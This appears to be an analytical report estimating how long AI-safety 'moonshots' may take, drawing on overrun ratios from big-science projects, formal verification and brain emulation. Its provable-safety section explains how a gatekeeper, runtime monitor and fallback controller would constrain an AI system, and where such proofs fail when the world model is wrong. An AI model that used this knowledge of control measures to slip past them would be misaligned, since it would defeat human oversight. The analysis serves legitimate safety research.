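The Human Genome Project is the standard example of big science that finished ahead of schedule. It officially began in October 1990 with a plan to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years. The project's leaders revised their goals in 1993 because work was moving faster than expected, and in 1998 they moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003. They announced a rough draft in June 2000 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

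In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter helped found a rival company, later named Celera, that promised to sequence the genome in three years. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, then announced a large increase in its funding for the public project, which published its faster schedule five months after Venter's company appeared. Competition probably sped up the work, but sequencing methods were also improving, and the two effects are hard to separate.

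In 1998, eight years into the 15-year Human Genome Project, the public laboratories had finished only about 6% of the sequence. A forecaster who extrapolated from that percentage would have predicted that the work would take more than 130 years in total. But the laboratories had spent the early years making maps and improving the technology, and they then sequenced most of the genome in a few years.

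The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the part of the genome that contains most genes, but it left out long stretches of highly repetitive DNA and had several hundred smaller gaps. The laboratories' machines read DNA in short pieces, and a short piece from a repetitive region could fit in many places. Researchers needed new machines that could read much longer pieces, and buying more of the old ones wouldn't have helped. In 2022, the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium used the new machines to fill in the missing 8% of the genome.

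The 2003 milestone took 12.5 years against a planned 15, a ratio of 0.83. The gapless genome of 2022 took 31.5 years, a ratio of 2.1, and still lacked a Y chromosome, which researchers completed in 2023.

The first 92% of the human genome took 12.5 years to sequence, and the last 8% took another 19. Researchers could schedule the easy part because the method already existed, but the hard part had to wait for an invention. The project's leaders had good reasons to stop in 2003, since the incomplete sequence was very useful. An alignment moonshot may not be able to stop early, because a safety proof with a gap can fail at that gap.

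### Apollo, Webb and Artemis

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, and its crew got home four days later. The planned duration was 8.6 years and the actual duration was 8.2 years, a ratio of actual to planned time of 0.95.

Kennedy's deadline had some slack. An early draft of the speech had named 1967, and NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked for a less specific date. If the deadline had been the end of 1967, the landing would have been about a year and a half late, and the program would have taken about 1.2 times as long as planned.

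Apollo also had extraordinary resources. It cost about $26 billion in the dollars of the time, employed some 400,000 people at its peak, and helped push NASA's share of the federal budget above 4%. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, engineers redesigned the capsule and no crew flew for 21 months. NASA then made up time, landing astronauts on the Moon nine months after the end of the first crewed flight, Apollo 7. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026) reports that NASA's current administrator wants to repeat that pace.

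In 1997 NASA hoped to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007 for about half a billion dollars. It launched on December 25, 2021, and had cost about $10 billion by then. Measured from 1997, the project took about 2.4 times as long as planned. Measured from 2011, when NASA adopted a new schedule with a launch in October 2018, it took about 1.5 times as long. The telescope needed several inventions, including a folding mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, but an independent review in 2010 blamed the cost growth and delays mainly on budgeting and management, because the project hadn't set aside enough money for problems. Workers later cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and they also had to find and replace loose fasteners.

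Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, shows that an ambitious deadline doesn't always accelerate the work. NASA was planning a landing in 2028 until March 2019, when the White House moved the date to 2024. Republic World's *Artemis III Delayed Again* reports that the agency then postponed the landing several times and in December 2024 was aiming for mid-2027. The date has since returned to 2028, and NASA's latest update, *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (Deal, November 2026), keeps it there, with a test in Earth orbit in 2027. If NASA lands in 2028, the work will have taken 1.5 to 1.7 times as long, counted from March 2019, as the 2024 deadline allowed, and about as long as the earlier schedule allowed.

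SpaceX's Starship recently completed its first orbital test flight, while Blue Origin's full-size lander has not flown, according to KSL's *'The most complicated launch campaign ever'* (2026). A Blue Origin rocket exploded in May 2026 and destroyed its launch site. Neither company's lander has carried a crew or docked with a spacecraft carrying astronauts. GAO found that key demonstrations for the first lander, including moving fuel between spacecraft, were already more than a year late.

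NASA has responded by simplifying the mission. It has paused its planned space station near the Moon, dropped an upgraded rocket, and decided to use lighter, less complex spacesuits for the first landing. These changes may help it meet the 2028 date, though partly by doing less than it originally planned.

### What GAO's totals measure

NASA's less famous projects seem to keep closer to schedule. GAO reported in July 2026 that only two of the agency's 18 major projects in development had been delayed over the past year, by one month each. A probe that studies the edge of the solar system had launched three months ahead of its committed date.

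The total delay of the 18 NASA projects nevertheless rose from 13.1 to 14 years. It rose because two projects that had finished early left the list, so their time savings no longer offset the other projects' delays. The combined delay of the projects that GAO tracked in both years fell by a month.

The total is about to fall for an equally misleading reason, which is that three delayed projects have flown and will leave the list. The Orion capsule accounts for 3 years of delay, and the supersonic aircraft and radar satellite discussed earlier account for another 6.5. Without them, the total should drop below five years if nothing else changes. The total also fell this way in 2024, from 20.9 years to 14.5, mainly because a rocket and its launch equipment left the list after delays of four years each, as NASA Watch's *GAO Report* explains. Cancelled projects can disappear from the total too,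 along with any delay they would have had.

Annual figures also make the projects look more reliable than they are, because most projects can avoid a new delay in any given year even if many finish late. In 2024, 13 of 16 projects reported no new delay, according to GAO (2024). But if every project had a 3 in 16 chance of slipping each year, independently of previous years, only about 35% would get through five years without slipping. At the 2026 rate of 2 in 18, about 55% would.

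### The cases compared

| Program and milestone | Original date | Later dates | Outcome | Ratio | Main cause of delay, or of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fusion demonstration reactor, level II | 2005 | 2020 | Not built | At least 1.7 | Budgets far below the plan; unsolved engineering |
| ITER, first operation | 2016 | 2019, 2025, 2034 | Not finished | 2.8 if it starts in 2034 | Manufacturing, assembly, regulation |
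| National Ignition Facility, ignition | 2012 | None firm | 2022 | 2.5 to 3.9 | Physics that simulations had missed |
| Genome, 2003 standard | 2005 | 2003 | 2003 | 0.83 | Improving methods, divisible work, competition |
| Genome, without gaps | 2005 | None firm | 2022 | 2.1 | New reading technology required |
| Apollo, Moon landing | End of 1969 | None | July 1969 | 0.95 | Huge budget, fixed goal |
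| Webb telescope, launch | 2007 | 2014, 2018 | 2021 | 2.4 | Thin reserves, new hardware, mistakes |
| Artemis, Moon landing | 2024 | 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028 | Not finished | 1.5 to 1.7 if it lands in 2028 | Landers, heat shield, spacesuits |

ITER's ratio of 2.8, measured from the 2006 agreement, overstates its overrun, because the operation planned for 2034 is much more ambitious than the first plasma originally planned.

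### What punctual programs had in common

Apollo and the 2003 genome sequence are the only clear successes in the table. With only two successes and several plausible explanations, it is easy to find one that fits both. The late programs are more useful for testing the explanations, because any feature they shared with the successes can't have been enough to keep a program on schedule.

Both successes, the Human Genome Project and Apollo, relied on known science. Sequencing worked before 1990, and the laws of motion used to send a spacecraft to the Moon were centuries old. But Webb and Artemis also used known physics and still ran late, even though NASA had already landed people on the Moon six times. Known science therefore seems more like a requirement for finishing on time than a guarantee of it. Ignition and the gapless genome both needed something that nobody had yet, and both took at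 least twice as long as planned.

A measure of progress is useful for forecasting only if it covers whatever is likely to finish last. Measuring the rate of progress helped the genome project because its leaders could count finished letters and knew roughly how many were left. Fusion researchers measured a 100 million-fold increase in power, but they could not use it to predict how long it would take to develop a machine that could run continuously, breed its own tritium and survive the radiation.

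The Human Genome Project also shows the benefit of work that many people can do at once. Laboratories in six countries could divide up the chromosomes, and a slow laboratory could hand part of its share to a faster one. ITER's members also make its parts in parallel, but a magnet factory that finishes early can't make a missing section of the vacuum chamber, so the assembly team has to wait. Adding laboratories therefore speeds up sequencing much more than adding factories speeds up building a reactor.

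Apollo may have kept to its schedule better than Artemis because it had a fixed goal that everyone could understand, while Artemis has changed its missions, rockets and suits. The genome project weakens this explanation, because it finished early partly by accepting gaps that its methods couldn't close. The Webb telescope also weakens it, because Webb kept its basic purpose and was still late. A fixed goal may do less to speed up a program than to help people measure its delays honestly.

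Apollo and the genome project got money when they needed it. American fusion lost funding as its machines became more expensive, and Webb started without enough reserves. Funding can pay for a second attempt when the first fails, but it can't ensure that the second works, and extra money may not restore the original date once a project is late. ITER's new schedule will cost another €5 billion and still puts tritium operation four years later than before. The National Ignition Facility kept operating after 2012 and needed ten more years to reach ignition.

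The factor with the best evidence for keeping a program on schedule is known science, because every program that had to wait for a discovery or a new kind of instrument ran far past its target date. Alignment moonshots, by definition, can't rely on known science alone. Some may still contain large parts that resemble genome sequencing, where a method already works and many people can share a countable amount of work. A forecaster should estimate those parts separately.

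### Why famous cases can mislead

These programs aren't a random sample. People remember Webb for its long delay and Apollo for its success, but few outside the field remember a satellite that launched three months early. An average of the ratios in the table would therefore mostly reflect which programs people remember.

GAO found that most of the 53 major NASA projects completed since 2009 had avoided significant cost overruns, and that three of them accounted for almost half of the total overrun. Someone who knew only those three would think that NASA almost always goes far over budget, but leaving them out would omit almost half of the overrun. Delays may be similarly concentrated, since three of the 18 projects on GAO's 2026 list account for about two-thirds of the total delay.

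The famous cases may also make research look too successful. Ignition and the gapless genome are in the table because people eventually achieved them, and most failed attempts at new science leave no well-known date to compare with the outcome. When such programs succeed, their ratio can be 2 to 4.

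## Provable-safety programs: published schedules and the record of formal verification

Provable safety is unusual among the moonshots because engineers have been doing part of it for decades. Formal verification means using machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it to build a secure operating-system kernel and a trustworthy compiler. But nobody has a mathematical model of the world good enough to prove much about a highly capable AI acting in it. The most ambitious published schedules depend on modelling the world, and the track record of formal verification is mostly in software.

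### How a gatekeeper would work

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, set out the main design in ARIA's 2024 thesis, the original plan for the agency's Safeguarded AI programme. He called it a gatekeeper because an AI system could act only within limits the gatekeeper had verified.

The design has the three parts of any provable-safety program: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a power grid, AI systems would help draft the model, and human experts would audit it because every later step relies on it. People would then write the specification with help from AI. One of Dalrymple's example specifications sets an upper limit on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

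Next, developers train a controller for the grid, and an AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small, simple program then checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker rejects faulty ones.

A toy example shows why checking can be so much easier than searching. Suppose a robot walks along a path that ends at a cliff. In the world model, each step takes it one meter toward the cliff with probability 1/3 and one meter away with probability 2/3. An AI system proposes the certificate B(x) = (1/2)ˣ, where x is the distance to the cliff in meters. The checker confirms that B is never negative, that it equals 1 at the edge, and that its average value doesn't rise from one step to the next:

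1/3 × (1/2)ˣ⁻¹ + 2/3 × (1/2)ˣ⁺¹ = (1/2)ˣ.

By a standard theorem, a quantity with these properties that starts at B(x) has at most a B(x) chance of ever reaching 1. A robot that starts 10 meters from the edge therefore has at most a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of ever falling. Checking B takes one line of algebra, although finding it takes insight or a long search.

The proof can still fail if the model is wrong, so the design includes a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model while the system runs. If the system can't verify that the main controller is safe, it switches to a simpler backup with stronger guarantees but worse performance.

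### The 2023 roadmap

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the open agency architecture, was much larger. Kolly and Segerie describe a world model that would draw on about two million scientific papers and cover everything from quantum chemistry upward. Dalrymple agreed that it would be one of humanity's biggest science projects but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

The roadmap, published in April 2023, gave dates for the fastest case. The table compares those dates and ARIA's later plans with what had happened by December 2026.

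| Planned step | Date | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap stage 1: early research projects | Q3 2023 | Missed |
| Stage 2: first projects inside AI companies | Q4 2023 | Changed |
| Stage 3: AI companies jointly commit to invest | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Early date missed; final date not yet due |
| Stage 4: international consortium | 2029 | Not yet due |
| ARIA 2024: £18 million machine-learning project | During the programme | Cancelled in November 2025 |
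| ARIA 2024: demonstration in one narrow domain | End of the programme | Changed; not yet due |
| ARIA 2026: verified security software | November 2027 | Not yet due |

Either Kolly or Segerie graded the first three stages nearly two years later. By then AI systems could more or less write models in PRISM, a language for describing random processes, mainly because AI had improved in general. Researchers had not built the tools to guide proof searches or the toy world model, which was to be a version of the video game *Super Mario*.

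They were still working on the meta-ontology, a common framework for different kinds of mathematical model. A model of a factory might need differential equations for a chemical reaction and a random process for machine breakdowns, and a proof about the whole factory has to combine them. In May 2026 Ammann, who took over the programme from Dalrymple, still listed finding such a framework as an aim. If the roadmap meant that researchers would finish it by September 2023, about five months after publication, the overrun ratio was already at least 7. But that date was the fastest case, and only about one in ten of Buehler's thesis students finished by their best-case dates.

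The co-author graded stage 3 more generously, calling it "almost here" because ARIA had put millions into the plan and well-known researchers had signed a paper supporting it. Those were real achievements, but the stage required competing AI companies to agree to spend more on the approach. No such agreement has been announced, so a forecaster should count the early date as missed.

The 2028 and 2029 limits were based on when each step was needed. The consortium, for example, had to exist by 2029 so that people who wanted faster AI progress wouldn't see it as a slowdown. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely, which makes stage 4 doubtful even though its date hasn't passed.

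### What ARIA promised, and what it changed

The 2024 thesis set a much smaller goal for the end of the programme than the roadmap did. Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. An AI tool or controller would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a use worth billions of pounds if fully deployed.

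Dalrymple also mentioned a far larger milestone, using AI systems with proven safety limits to protect humanity from rogue AIs, and a time frame of under 15 years. He was describing what governments and companies would have to believe before they would cooperate, not giving a schedule. In his simple game-theory model, rivals choose between developing AI safely and racing ahead, and cooperation becomes rational only if the safe route is short enough and profitable enough along the way.

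ARIA's 2024 thesis illustrates the model with three durations. Dalrymple put the perceived duration of the work at 30 years now and 13 after a successful programme, and the actual duration after such a programme at 10. He didn't derive any of these figures from a list of tasks. The 10-year figure is an assumption in the argument for cooperation, so it isn't evidence of how long the work would take.

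ARIA changed the programme before its main demonstration was due. It had planned to give one nonprofit £18 million to develop AI that could build world models and search for proofs, and had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals. It cancelled the project in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. He added that he would more likely than not have selected none of the teams.

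This cancellation is neither a success nor an ordinary delay. If general models can soon do the work, ARIA saved £18 million and perhaps some time. But that was Dalrymple's forecast, and nobody had yet shown that these models could run the whole gatekeeper process.

The more important change for judging the schedule came in early 2026, when ARIA dropped its planned second phase of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, according to its programme page. It let the first-phase projects continue but moved the main demonstrations to cybersecurity. Ammann's new thesis, which followed in May, allocates the £18 million to software tools and sets an end date of late 2027.

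ARIA's cybersecurity call offered £20 million for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the original team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Work was due to begin in September 2026 and end in November 2027.

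By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In early December it was inviting further applications on its funding page, to be reviewed every quarter. A team that joins in 2027 will have less than a year to finish, because the end date hasn't moved.

ARIA could meet that date with excellent results and still not deliver what it promised in 2024. A verified program that handles remote logins would be useful, but proving it correct doesn't require a model of weather, demand or human behavior. The original schedule allowed about three and a half years, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, for a demonstration on a physical system. ARIA dropped the phase that would have produced the demonstration, so nobody will learn whether that was enough time. A forecaster should treat the cybersecurity work as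 a new project that started in 2026, and not calculate an overrun ratio for the original one.

### How long verification has taken

The best-known verification projects show that a small team can prove remarkable results in about five years. The labor figures below for seL4 and CompCert come from ARIA's cybersecurity call.

| Project | What the team proved | Labor | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | An operating-system kernel does what its specification requires | About 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code | About 5 years, to 2009 |
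| CompCert | A compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates | About 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of proof | Roughly 4 years to the first release |
| HACMS | Key software on drones and other vehicles resists classes of attack | Many teams | About 4.5 years from 2012 |
| Flyspeck | No arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual stack of oranges | 22 authors | 11.6 years, to 2014 |

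At seL4's rate of about 340 lines per person-year, verifying a million lines of code would take 2,900 person-years. That may be too low, because Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly as systems grow.

A second project of the same kind should take less work. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that it had spent about 20 person-years on the proof, nine of them on tools and methods that others could reuse. It estimated that a similar kernel would take about eight person-years, including design and programming. A team of four could do that in two years if it could divide up the work.

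HACMS, a program run by the US military's research agency DARPA, tested whether such proofs hold up outside the laboratory. Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, led it. In 2015 hackers had six weeks to attack Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. They started with access to part of its computer system and still couldn't take control. Engineers had verified only some of the software on board and used seL4 to keep the rest away from the critical parts, which is much quicker than proving every line correct. The proofs were about what attackers could make the software do and didn't cover whether the helicopter would stay in the air in a storm.

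Flyspeck is the only one of the four with a well-known forecast. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the sphere-packing result in 1998, but the referees could not fully check it, so in 2003 he started a project to have computers verify every step. He estimated it would take around 20 years of work. His team finished in August 2014, which gives an overrun ratio of 0.58 if he meant calendar years. If he meant 20 years of one person's labor, the project may have exceeded the estimate, since the final paper has 22 authors.

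Hales also started with an advantage that a moonshot lacks, a complete proof that experts already believed. His team had to translate it, repair gaps and run large computations, but they didn't have to discover whether the theorem was true. Flyspeck therefore supports a short schedule only when people already know how the proof should go.

All four projects succeeded, but counting the failures before them makes the record look much slower. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify an operating-system kernel in the 1970s and completed only about a fifth of the proofs. The seL4 proof came three decades later. John McCarthy and James Painter proved a toy compiler correct in 1967, about 40 years before CompCert's first release. Anyone who uses seL4's five years as a comparison assumes that today's program resembles the attempt that worked rather than the one in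 the 1970s.

### Whether the proof is the slow part

Skeptics object that before researchers can prove an AI is safe in the real world, they have to model that world and define harm precisely, which may take far longer than the proof.

Verified software doesn't fit this objection well. The seL4 team wrote the main specification in about four person-months, less than 2% of the time it spent on the proof. Hales could state his theorem in a few lines. In both cases the proof took nearly all the effort. If modelling takes most of the effort in a provable-safety program, the time spent on these projects mainly reflects proof work, the part that would matter least to the program's schedule.

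A skeptical reviewer of the roadmap, commenting below Kolly and Segerie's post, doubts that anyone could build a robot factory designed by a very capable AI and prove it safe by Dalrymple's method, although an AI that couldn't be used for such things would have limited value. The reviewer also finds it very implausible that a good enough simulation of the world would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. Andrew Dickson similarly argued in a 2024 essay that mathematics can guarantee facts about a model but not about the physical world, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model precisely.

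ARIA's own projects suggest that modelling takes a lot of groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals while building its mathematical models, according to ARIA's programme page. Supply chains are a favorable case, because Dalrymple had asked for domains that scientists already understood, could measure well and could predict, so that the main difficulty would be the number of interacting parts. People's responses to a persuasive AI would meet none of those conditions.

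In the cliff example, suppose the robot actually moves toward the edge with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3. Its chance of falling from 10 meters away is then (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, about 18 times the proven limit. If the true probability is 0.5 or more, the robot will eventually fall. The proof's algebra is still correct in both cases, but it assumed the wrong probability.

Dalrymple and his co-authors reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to describe everything, because the detail it needs depends on the task and on the harms in the specification. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if they know nothing about music. A cautious specification may likewise avoid having to model most of human psychology by forbidding the AI to affect people except in a few approved ways.

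The model can also allow for what scientists don't know. In the cliff example, the designers could specify only that the probability of stepping toward the edge is at most 0.4. The certificate (2/3)ˣ holds for every value in that range and proves a limit of 1.7%. This limit is weaker than 0.1% but applies under a wider range of conditions. Dalrymple hoped to do this on a large scale with infra-Bayesianism, a theory that plans for the worst case among many possible models. When Kolly and Segerie wrote, they knew of no simulation that had used it, and one of its inventors had told them that only three people in the world fully understood it.

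These replies work best for narrow tasks. Widening the range protects against errors that the designers can imagine, but it also weakens the guarantee, and a range that includes 0.5 allows no guarantee. A highly capable AI could also change things that the model omits because no earlier machine could affect them. For such an AI, the model might have to be either enormous or so cautious that the AI could do very little.

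Even in pure software, a proof can rest on faulty assumptions. ARIA acknowledges in its cybersecurity call that a specification may be incomplete and that designers may overlook a line of attack, so it pays an independent team to break what the others have verified. The attacks will also help in estimating schedules, because faster proving won't shorten the program much if most successful attacks exploit gaps in specifications.

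### What this implies for each milestone

Researchers can already prove properties of AI agents that play simple Atari games, so a single proof about a toy system can take months or less. A small demonstration of the whole gatekeeper process takes longer. The roadmap scheduled its toy world model for 2023, but nearly two years later nobody had made one. A commenter on the roadmap reports that ARIA later invited proposals for a video-game version. One to three years seems reasonable for a team funded to build the demonstration.

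Judging by the comparators, a verified software component should take about five years if it is the first of its kind and about two if it is similar to an earlier one. ARIA expects teams of two to four people to verify several targets in 10 to 15 months. That gives each team about two to five person-years, less than the eight that the seL4 developers estimated for a second kernel. The schedule is plausible only if the targets are smaller than a kernel or AI does much of the proving. The results should show by the end of 2027 whether it was realistic.

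None of the four comparators reached the milestone of a physical control system. HACMS came closest, but it took 4.5 years to secure software and did not prove that a vehicle would behave safely in its surroundings. Adding a year of real operation gives 5.5 years, not counting time for modelling. A program that starts in 2027 would therefore be unlikely to finish before about 2033, unless AI speeds up the work or the team starts with a good existing model.

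No comparator shows how long it would take to establish a limit on the harm from a highly capable AI. Dalrymple's 10 years would end in about 2037 if they began when ARIA's programme finishes, but he chose that figure for a model of cooperation, not as a plan. Fusion ignition and the gapless genome, which also depended on missing science, took about two to four times as long as planned. The same ratios would turn 10 years into 20 to 40, a range that includes the 30 years he attributed to current opinion. This estimate is rough because the 10 years were never a schedule. It is still hard to dismiss, because verified kernels and compilers took three or four decades to get from the first attempts to the first full successes, even though those researchers only had to model a computer.

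## Brain emulation programs: past promises and current estimates

Unlike formal verification, brain emulation has no finished projects. Nobody has emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The evidence on how long emulation takes therefore comes from missed target dates, partial results and the time individual steps have taken.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Emulating a brain requires recording it while it is alive, mapping its connections and modelling it. Mapping is the easiest of these tasks to mistake for the whole job, because people can see when a map is finished. Biologists published a map of the connections in the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and 40 years later they still can't use it to emulate the worm faithfully.

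David Dalrymple, writing on LessWrong as davidad, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with the component symbols erased. If researchers had only the worm's connectome, and each of its 300 neurons could either excite or inhibit its neighbors, the same map would fit 2³⁰⁰ different models, or about 10⁹⁰. Other experiments have ruled out most of these, but researchers also need the strength and timing of every connection.

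Much of the missing information is chemical. Electron microscopes reveal little about the proteins in a neuron's membrane, which determine how it responds to signals. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, Dalrymple put the chance that these proteins would block an emulation project at about 70%. He put the chance for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at about 30%.

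Recordings can supply some of the missing values, but they aren't enough either. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers have to stimulate A and see whether B responds.

Recording neural activity is the task furthest from completion in large brains. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements per second. Microscopes can now record a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Recording all 70 million mouse neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second, 700 times more. If the growth of the past 40 years continued, researchers would be able to record a whole mouse brain at that rate in about 26 years and a whole human brain in about 55.

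That extrapolation may be too hopeful, because electrodes damage the tissue they enter and light doesn't reach deep neurons. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), expects complete mouse recordings late this century, if ever. A mouse emulation before then would need a way to infer neurons' behavior from their structure and chemistry. Schons calls this approach speculative, and Zanichelli and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.

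### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals, in 2013. Schons recounts that its planned budget was roughly €1 billion over a decade.

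In July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission that criticized the Human Brain Project's narrow focus and management and threatened a boycott. Many critics thought a simulation of the whole human brain was premature. They were competing for the same research money, but anyone who asked only the project's leaders for a date would have missed their view. The project then changed its leadership and put more emphasis on shared data and software. It ended in 2023 without producing the simulated human brain that Markram had described.

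Blue Brain produced useful tools and partial models of rat brains, one with 4.2 million neurons. If a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse, that model includes about 2% of a rat's neurons.

By 2026, 17 years had passed since Markram's ten-year estimate, so the overrun ratio was at least 1.7. The final ratio could be much higher, because nobody is close to finishing. If someone emulates a human brain in 2048, it will be 3.9. The Human Brain Project was much closer to schedule if judged by its revised goals, since it ran for its planned decade.

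### The worm that would be finished by 2014

OpenWorm, which Stephen Larson co-founded, aims to simulate all of the worm's roughly 1,000 cells, including its 302 neurons, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson*. Its developers relied largely on data from dead worms. Dalrymple wanted to use light to switch neurons on and off in living worms thousands of times and build a model from the responses.

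In a 2011 comment on LessWrong, davidad wrote, "I expect to be finished with C. elegans in 2-3 years." He added that he would be "Extremely Suprised" [sic] if nobody had solved the problem by 2020. When another user asked for odds, he gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020.

Dalrymple assigned 0.04% of the remaining 0.2% to a disaster that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% to the worm being so hard that the project took eight years. He admitted that his estimate probably reflected the planning fallacy, but wrote that "being aware of the planning fallacy does not make it go away." He also declined to define a strict test of completion, because his own test was whether the result felt satisfying.

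Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that Dalrymple abandoned his project in 2012 and that simulating the worm was still an open problem 14 years after his comment, at least 4.7 times the longer of his two estimates. The ratio isn't a fair measure of his own work, which stopped after about a year. But his forecast for 2020 covered success by anyone, so it still counts as a miss even though he left.

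Other researchers later did much of the experiment he had proposed. Andrew Leifer's group activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signals spread, according to a study quoted in the comments on *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 LessWrong post about the lack of progress on the worm. Even that didn't lead directly to a complete emulation. Lack of money explains some of the delay, since few people have worked on the worm, but the animal is also harder to study than its size suggests. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second, and no current software can follow all the shapes its body makes. The best recordings of a freely moving worm cover less than a third of its neurons.

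### What exists now

The table's figures for the share of neurons recorded are Schons's estimates. No species yet has both a finished wiring map and recordings of nearly all its neurons.

| Species | Neurons recorded | What models can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 50% | Crawl in a virtual body | Few behaviors, often inaccurate |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% | Respond to moving scenes, including in a swimming robot | Wiring map still unfinished in 2025 |
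| Fruit fly | About 1% | Predict activity during feeding and grooming | No learning, flight or social behavior |
| Mouse | About 2% | Match some activity in a piece of visual cortex | Connections inferred from partial data |
| Human | Almost none | Run 86 billion simplified neurons | Connections mostly guessed |

The human entry is the least like an emulation, though it sounds the most impressive. Researchers at Fudan University ran the model in 2024 on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

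The fly model is much closer to an emulation because it uses a real wiring map. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave it simulated sugar signals, and the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding.

A convincing video of a virtual fly would not by itself show that anyone had emulated one. NeuroMechFly, a detailed virtual fly body, already walks, grooms and flies using controllers that engineers designed or trained. If a company connects a brain model to such a body, outsiders should ask which movements come from the model's wiring and which from the controllers. They could also disable the same few neurons in the model and in real flies, and check whether both lose the same behavior. Independent tests matter because the experts often have a stake in the result. Shiu, for example,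 co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company.

A zebrafish project indicates how long the first two tasks take together. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva and then scanned the same brain, after hundreds of failed attempts. Schons reports that the work began in 2019, has cost more than $10 million, and should yield the full map in 2026. Collecting data from one animal with 100,000 neurons would then have taken about seven years, not counting the time needed to build a complete model from the data.

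### A mouse connectome in 17 years or five

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. As Schons summarizes the estimate, 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, costing $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron, at a cost of another $7 billion to $21 billion. In 2026 Schons described a way to make the same map in about five years for $100 million.

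His revision relies on three advances, all of which have worked on a small scale.

| Advance | What researchers have demonstrated | What the estimate extrapolates |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling the tissue with a polymer, so that light microscopes can see fine detail | Tracing neurons in small pieces of mouse cortex; separately, imaging whole mouse brains at lower resolution | Fine detail and high speed together, across a whole brain |
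| Labeling neurons with combinations of proteins that act as color codes | Matching separated fragments of the same neuron in early tests | Reliable labels across 70 million neurons |
| Software that corrects tracing errors | About 80 times less human checking | The same saving across a whole brain, including its longest neurons |

An estimate of $100 million is probably too low for a first map. Dividing Wellcome's checking costs by 80 leaves about $90 million to $260 million, and adding the original imaging costs brings the total to between $290 million and $560 million. To reach $100 million, imaging would also have to become much cheaper. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and each further one in the tens of millions. Even these figures depend on software doing nearly all the checking.

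Five years is also short compared with past work. Researchers needed about five years to digitize the wiring of the fly's brain, and a mouse brain has more than 10,000 times the volume. They have densely reconstructed only one cubic millimeter of mouse brain, and have carefully checked only a small fraction of the neurons in it.

The US National Institutes of Health has a more cautious schedule. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If scanning started then and took five years, the map would be ready in 2038, 12 years after Schons's essay. Twelve years seems a better central estimate than five for a program that still has to combine the new methods, though five could be right for a well-funded team that already has them working together.

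Wellcome's 17-year figure should be revised down because the cost of checking has fallen, but this shortens only one of the three tasks. A team could finish the mouse's wiring map in 2031 and still lack the recordings and rules needed to build a model that behaves like a mouse.

### The rules of learning

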